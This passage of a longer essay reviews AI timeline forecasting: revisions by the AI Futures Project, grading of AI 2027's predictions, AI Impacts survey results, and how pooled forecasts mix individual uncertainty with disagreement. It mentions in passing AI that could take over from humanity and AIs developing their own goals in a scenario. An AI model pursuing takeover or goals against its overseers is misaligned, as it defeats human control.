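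A run of revisions in one direction suggests that the forecaster was slow to learn from the evidence. Anyone who can predict that their median will fall next year should lower it now. In 2021 Lifland deliberately leaned towards later dates because he thought people drawn to AI safety were biased towards early ones. His starting view was close to Karnofsky's, with a little more than a 10% chance by 2036, so by 2025 his median was probably earlier than the start of his original 80% interval.

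Most revisions in 2026 went the other way. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, moved the forecasts slightly earlier again. Its authors felt somewhat more confident, and Kokotajlo was struck that three ways of extrapolating to this milestone gave almost the same answer. But all three fed into the same underlying model, so they could agree even if that model was wrong.

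Less than three months later, the model failed a test. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. All the authors now expect AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027. The revision relies on an uncertain estimate, since METR wouldn't have been surprised by an overall rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. Still, the published distribution had put a low probability on a measurable event, and within months its authors were looking for what they had got wrong.

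*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, but it also devotes a section to the many sceptics.

These newer forecasts can still be hard to show wrong for a reason unrelated to their width. Since August, the AI Futures Project has forecast what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If 2027 ends without the predicted AI, the forecasters and their critics will first have to agree on whether a government or company deliberately slowed development.

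### Does naming a year help?

*AI 2027* is a less plain test than the one Yudkowsky wanted. When it was published in April 2025, its authors Kokotajlo and Lifland had medians of 2028 and 2031. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explains that they tried to describe the most likely course of events but had to fill in details they thought improbable. He recalls giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the AIs develop in the story.

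Many readers took the title as a prediction anyway. When the authors released a new model, newspapers including the *Guardian* reported that the authors now expected dangerous AI to arrive later. As the AI Futures Project complained, some articles compared the old mode with a new median. The mode is usually earlier than the median, so the comparison would have shown a delay even if nobody had changed their mind.

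Yudkowsky disliked the title and said in the 2025 argument that it gave up credibility in 2027 for short-term gains. This objection is in tension with his praise for his own plain error in 1999. Another participant thought people who expect AI soon should say so loudly, partly so that everyone can see that they were wrong if it doesn't come. Kokotajlo replied to Yudkowsky that he hadn't been attached to the title and would probably have changed it if Yudkowsky had objected in time.

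A forecast that names a year can be fairly tested only if it also gives a probability. Anthropic has predicted extremely capable AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expects this to be clearly falsified by the middle of that year. But the post also notes that some of Anthropic's statements sound like a probability above 50% and others don't. If the date passes without such AI, critics will be able to say that Anthropic was wrong, but not how wrong. They could calculate the exact scoring penalty for Kokotajlo's forecast, because it gives a probability of 27% by 2028.

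### What can be graded already

Yudkowsky suggested a better test in his dialogue. He argued that a model good enough to produce a median of 2050 should also make some bold predictions about the next few years. Bio Anchors did make one about spending, and Alexander judges that forecast, which included a $1 billion training run in 2025, to have been close. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, whose answers Hadshar fed into Cotra's model, expected the largest run to cost $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and only $300 million in 2050. The boom in data centres has already discredited this forecast, decades before anyone could check the late median it helped to produce.

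Another early result came from the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in 2025. Yudkowsky had earlier put the chance of this happening by that year at no less than 16%, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had put it at 8%. The result favours Yudkowsky's forecast by two to one, while a failure would have favoured Christiano's by only about 1.1 to 1.

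*AI 2027* contains many smaller predictions of this kind. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this figure to about 75%, and by August they estimated the overall pace at 70–90%. They had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, to reach 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own predictions, but they had published them in advance, and they published the results in a spreadsheet that anyone can check.

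Other forecasters made similar errors in a survey on AI progress in 2025 run by AI Digest, a site that explains AI trends. Respondents expected a score of 88% on the same software test by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. Whether forecasters seem to have been too excited about AI or not excited enough therefore depends on which measure you check.

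Results like these can't settle the long-range question. Epoch AI found that respondents who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores, so the scores provide some evidence about timelines. But a person can expect rapid benchmark gains and still have a late median if they think benchmarks measure little of what a job requires. Epoch AI calls this a crucial difference between Lifland and the automation company Mechanize. If two forecasters predict the same scores for next year, those scores can't show which of them is right about 2040.

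## Do wide forecasts hide real disagreement?

A published range can be wide because each forecaster is unsure, because the forecasters disagree, or because they understood the question differently. A pooled forecast shows only the total width, so a reader may mistake a range of decades for shared uncertainty when half the group is confident of one date and half of another.

### How pooling mixes doubt with disagreement

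When researchers average people's curves, as AI Impacts does, a simple rule gives the width of the result. *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts* (2024), a paper on economic surveys, takes it from work by Zarnowitz and Lambros in 1987:

variance of the pool = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means

Variance, the square of the standard deviation, measures spread. The average variance of the individual forecasts measures people's own uncertainty, and the variance of the forecasts' means measures disagreement between people.

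Suppose half of a group expects transformative AI around 2030, with a standard deviation of 2 years, and the other half expects it around 2060, with a standard deviation of 10 years. The variances within the two camps are 4 and 100, which average 52. Each camp's mean is 15 years from the overall mean of 2045, so the variance between the camps is 15², or 225. The pooled forecast therefore has a variance of 277, or a standard deviation of about 16.6 years, and 81% of that variance comes from disagreement between the camps. If both camps' forecasts are bell-shaped, the pooled forecast gives less than a 1% chance that transformative AI arrives in 2045.

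One unsure person could report the same mean and spread as the two camps combined, but would update differently on the same news. Suppose 2036 comes without transformative AI. The early camp had given this about a 1 in 700 chance, and the late camp 99%. An observer who had trusted the camps equally should now give the early camp almost no weight and expect transformative AI around 2060. A person with a single bell curve around 2045 would move only to about 2053. One assumption might also divide the camps, such as whether AI will soon be able to do AI research unaided. Evidence that it won't could move the early camp's forecast by decades, but would hardly change the forecast of someone whose doubts came from many small sources.

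The rule fails if anyone thinks AI may never arrive, because the mean date is then infinite. It still works for the probability of arrival by a given year. In the earlier example, one person gives a 90% chance of arrival by 2040 and the other gives 10%, so the pooled forecast is 50%. A yes-or-no event with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for the pool and 0.09 for each person, so disagreement accounts for the remaining 0.16.

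That 0.16 is also how much averaging the two forecasts improves the score. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) proves that, under a large family of scoring rules, an averaged forecast scores better than its members do on average, by exactly the amount of their disagreement. With squared error, where lower is better, the two people score 0.01 and 0.81 if AI arrives by 2040, an average of 0.41, while the averaged forecast scores 0.25. The gain is the same if AI doesn't arrive by then.

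Pooling is therefore sensible for someone who needs one number and can't tell who is right. But the review *Forecast combinations* (2022) warns that a pool can become underconfident as its members diverge, so that its 80% interval would contain the truth more than 80% of the time. Some of that extra width may be useful, since people who forecast AI tend to make their own ranges too narrow, but it doesn't mean that any one forecaster is that unsure.

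### How far apart AI researchers are

The 2023 AI Impacts survey asked some researchers about machines that could do every task, and others about machines that could do every occupation. Adamczewski (2024) combined the two sets of answers with equal weight in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* For full automation by 2048, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities between 1% and 60%. Even for 2103, the middle half ranged from 25% to 100%.

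For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found that the answers about occupations formed one large cluster of probabilities near zero and another near 100%, so the averaged curve passes through probabilities that few respondents gave. The answers about tasks were also spread out, but without two such distinct clusters.

In the raw answers about tasks, a typical researcher's own uncertainty was, by a rough measure, about as large as the disagreement between researchers. Among respondents asked for years, the median answers were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%, so a typical 80% interval was about 45 years wide. The middle 70% of answers for the 50% date ran from 7 to 50 years, a spread of 43 years.

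A more careful calculation on another group gives a similar split. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) collected forecasts from 339 experts on topics such as AI's electricity use and its scores on hard mathematics. Individual uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variation and disagreement between experts for 51%. The split depends on the subject. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked economists about growth, employment and inequality, and individual uncertainty accounted for about 80% of the variation.

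The researchers AI Impacts surveyed may not have known how far apart they were. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that only 10% of those asked thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about the date for all tasks. Yet in the raw answers, the median wait for a 50% chance was 20 years, while at least 15% gave 7 years or less and at least another 15% gave 50 years or more. The survey's main chart showed a 95% confidence interval around the average curve, which was thin because so many people had answered. A casual reader could mistake the band for the range of opinion. Adamczewski found that a band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart.

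The width of the pooled forecast also depends on how the analyst combines the respondents' curves. The original team took the mean probability in each year. Adamczewski preferred the median, the probability given by the middle respondent, though with "very low" confidence that it was an improvement.

| Question | Method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
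| Every occupation | Mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The span from 20% to 80% is 55 years for the median curve, 79 for the mean curve on tasks, and almost 800 for the mean curve on occupations. A narrow pooled forecast can hide disagreement even more thoroughly than a wide one, so the median curve's shorter span doesn't show that people agreed. If 51 of 100 people were sure of arrival by 2060 and the other 49 were sure it would take until 2200, the median curve would jump from near zero to near 100% by 2060.

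### Same event, different wording

In the published results, the 50% date was 2047 for machines doing every task and 2116 for machines doing every occupation. (Adamczewski's rerun, used in the table, moved the later date to 2110.) This 69-year gap is hard to explain as a difference between the events. 80,000 Hours points out that occupations are bundles of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Different opinions are also unlikely to explain the gap, because the survey assigned people to the questions at random. The gap also exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

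Grace's team didn't know the cause but suggested several possibilities. Only respondents asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before forecasting full automation, those asked about occupations had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking through particular jobs may have made full automation seem further away. Some respondents may also have imagined when employers would adopt the machines, although they were told to consider only feasibility.

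Whether the survey asked for years or probabilities also made a large difference. The 50% date for every task was 17 years away among respondents who gave years, and 34 years away among those who gave probabilities. The team didn't know which form was more accurate, so it gave the two groups equal weight, and part of the width of the pooled forecast therefore comes from how the question was asked.

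Adamczewski allows that a purist might call expert opinion unstable or undefined rather than divided. He still thinks the forms must be combined to get a usable result, and worries that separate results let people choose the one they like. Among 20 articles citing the survey, he found seven that gave a date for tasks or occupations. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but its *FAQ* still described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

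### Do forecasters mostly agree after all?

Ord responds to claims of a split by arguing that individual probability distributions are wide and overlap, and that some people emphasize early dates because they matter most, while others emphasize the dates they find most probable. In his Forethought essay, he adds that a simple mixture of the forecasts Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil gave in 2023 would be a reasonable forecast. Since then, Kokotajlo's distribution has moved later and Erdil's has moved earlier.

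The arithmetic can support Ord. If two people's means are ten years apart and each has a standard deviation of 20 years, the gap between their means accounts for only about 6% of the pooled variance. But people whose forecasts have similar tails may still plan differently. In the forecasts Ord reports, Kokotajlo gave a 63% chance of arrival before 2033, while Ord gave about a 20% chance of arrival within five years. Both forecasts extend past 2050, but they differ most over the years that matter for a decision made now.

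The essay's definition of "transformative" also makes agreement hard to judge. Ord gives three examples of the threshold: AI could take over from humanity if its aims were wrong, has made half of people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the global rate of technological progress. One reader objected that these are separate events that need separate, though related, forecasts. The reader thought faster progress would probably come before mass unemployment, and found it plausible that the ability to take over would come years after both. Another reader replied that AI able to do the first two would also speed up AI research so much that the ability to take over would soon follow. The two readers disagreed about the time between milestones, which a single forecast curve for "transformative AI" can't show.

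Forecasts from a 2022 tournament show how much a probability can depend on the milestone being forecast. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the superforecasters gave a 50% chance of "advanced AI" by 2060, but only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070 under another definition, even though the deadline was ten years later.

A precise definition makes forecasts easier to compare, provided that readers also notice the conditions attached. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asks about a commercial system that can outdo a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists,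 and a median date of 2050 if that happens. Half of the 80% therefore falls by 2050, which gives an overall chance of only about 40% by then. The overall chance probably reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065.

Better definitions would not remove all the disagreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), attributes much of it to different definitions and targets, but also reports that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Ord is right that arguing over headline dates exaggerates the differences between many forecasters, but the split among the AI Impacts respondents is too large to dismiss in the same way.

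### Is a single distribution too precise?

Some critics think a single distribution is too precise however wide it is, because it still gives an exact probability for every year. Suppose a modeller can find no reason to choose between a median wait for AGI of 40 years and one of 50. Choosing 45, or averaging the two distributions, assumes a balance of evidence that the modeller can't defend. These critics would keep both distributions and everything between them, without assigning weights. Such a set is called an imprecise credence. It can still exclude some dates. For example, one defender of the idea thinks AI is progressing too fast for a median of 2060 to be reasonable.

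Imprecise credences might explain why AI Impacts got earlier dates when it asked for years than when it asked for probabilities by fixed years. A person with several probability curves in mind might answer the first question with the earliest year in which any curve reaches 50%, and the second with the lowest probability on any curve. The second answer would imply a later date, as the survey found. But the numbers printed in the question could also influence people's answers, so this difference is weak evidence that they have several curves in mind.

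A wide set of credences may not be enough to settle a practical choice. The book in the earlier example would do twice as much good as the best immediate project if it came out in time. With a 40% chance that AI comes first, the writer should go ahead with the book. If the writer's set runs from 20% to 60%, the book is the better choice at the low end and the worse choice at the high end. A cautious rule based only on the worst case rejects the book, while a rule that allows any option favoured by some distribution in the set permits either project.

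A set of distributions better represents the view of a forecaster who has no grounds for choosing among them, and it does no harm when all of them support the same action. But a forecaster who includes medians from 40 to 50 years still has to explain why 39 is excluded. Ordinary scoring rules also require a single probability. For most published forecasts, a reasonable compromise is to give one working distribution and show how much it changes under other defensible assumptions.

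### Ways to publish disagreement

The simplest remedy is to publish the individual curves alongside the pooled one. Adamczewski shades the area containing the middle half of them, which shows the range of opinion without printing hundreds of lines. Keeping the separate forecasts also lets people learn from the outcome. Murphy and colleagues asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. The median answer was 60%, which on its own would hide the fact that a quarter of the experts gave more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%. Success by 2040 would favour the higher group by at least 2.7 to 1, and failure would favour the lower group by at least 3.6 to 1.

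Asking people to forecast under stated assumptions can show what they disagree about. Karger and colleagues asked economists how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress were by 2030, and what would happen to the economy in each case. Disagreement about how fast AI would progress accounted for only 0.3% of the variance in forecasts of GDP growth for 2030. Disagreement about growth at a given level of progress accounted for 16.1%, and most of the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty. More forecasts of AI capabilities would therefore do little to reduce these economists' disagreement about growth. The method relies on consistent answers, and the team had to discard 11–21% of the economists' distributions, depending on the question, because they were inconsistent with each other.

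The same approach could work for timelines. In a pilot, METR (2025) asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters what they would expect to happen to the pace of AI progress and to society after several hypothetical results. According to Epoch AI, Lifland and Erdil disagree about what benchmark gains imply. Each could estimate when remote work would be automated if AI passed a particular test in 2028. If their dates stayed far apart, faster progress on that test would not settle their dispute.

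An editable model lets people replace an assumption and see how much the forecast date changes. With some of the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gave a 3% chance that developers could afford enough computation for transformative AI by 2030, compared with about 8% with her own inputs. Adamczewski has released his code too, so anyone who prefers the mean to the median can make that change. Such tools work best for people who accept the model's structure. Yudkowsky rejected the comparison with brains altogether, so he couldn't have expressed his objection to Bio Anchors by changing one of Cotra's inputs.
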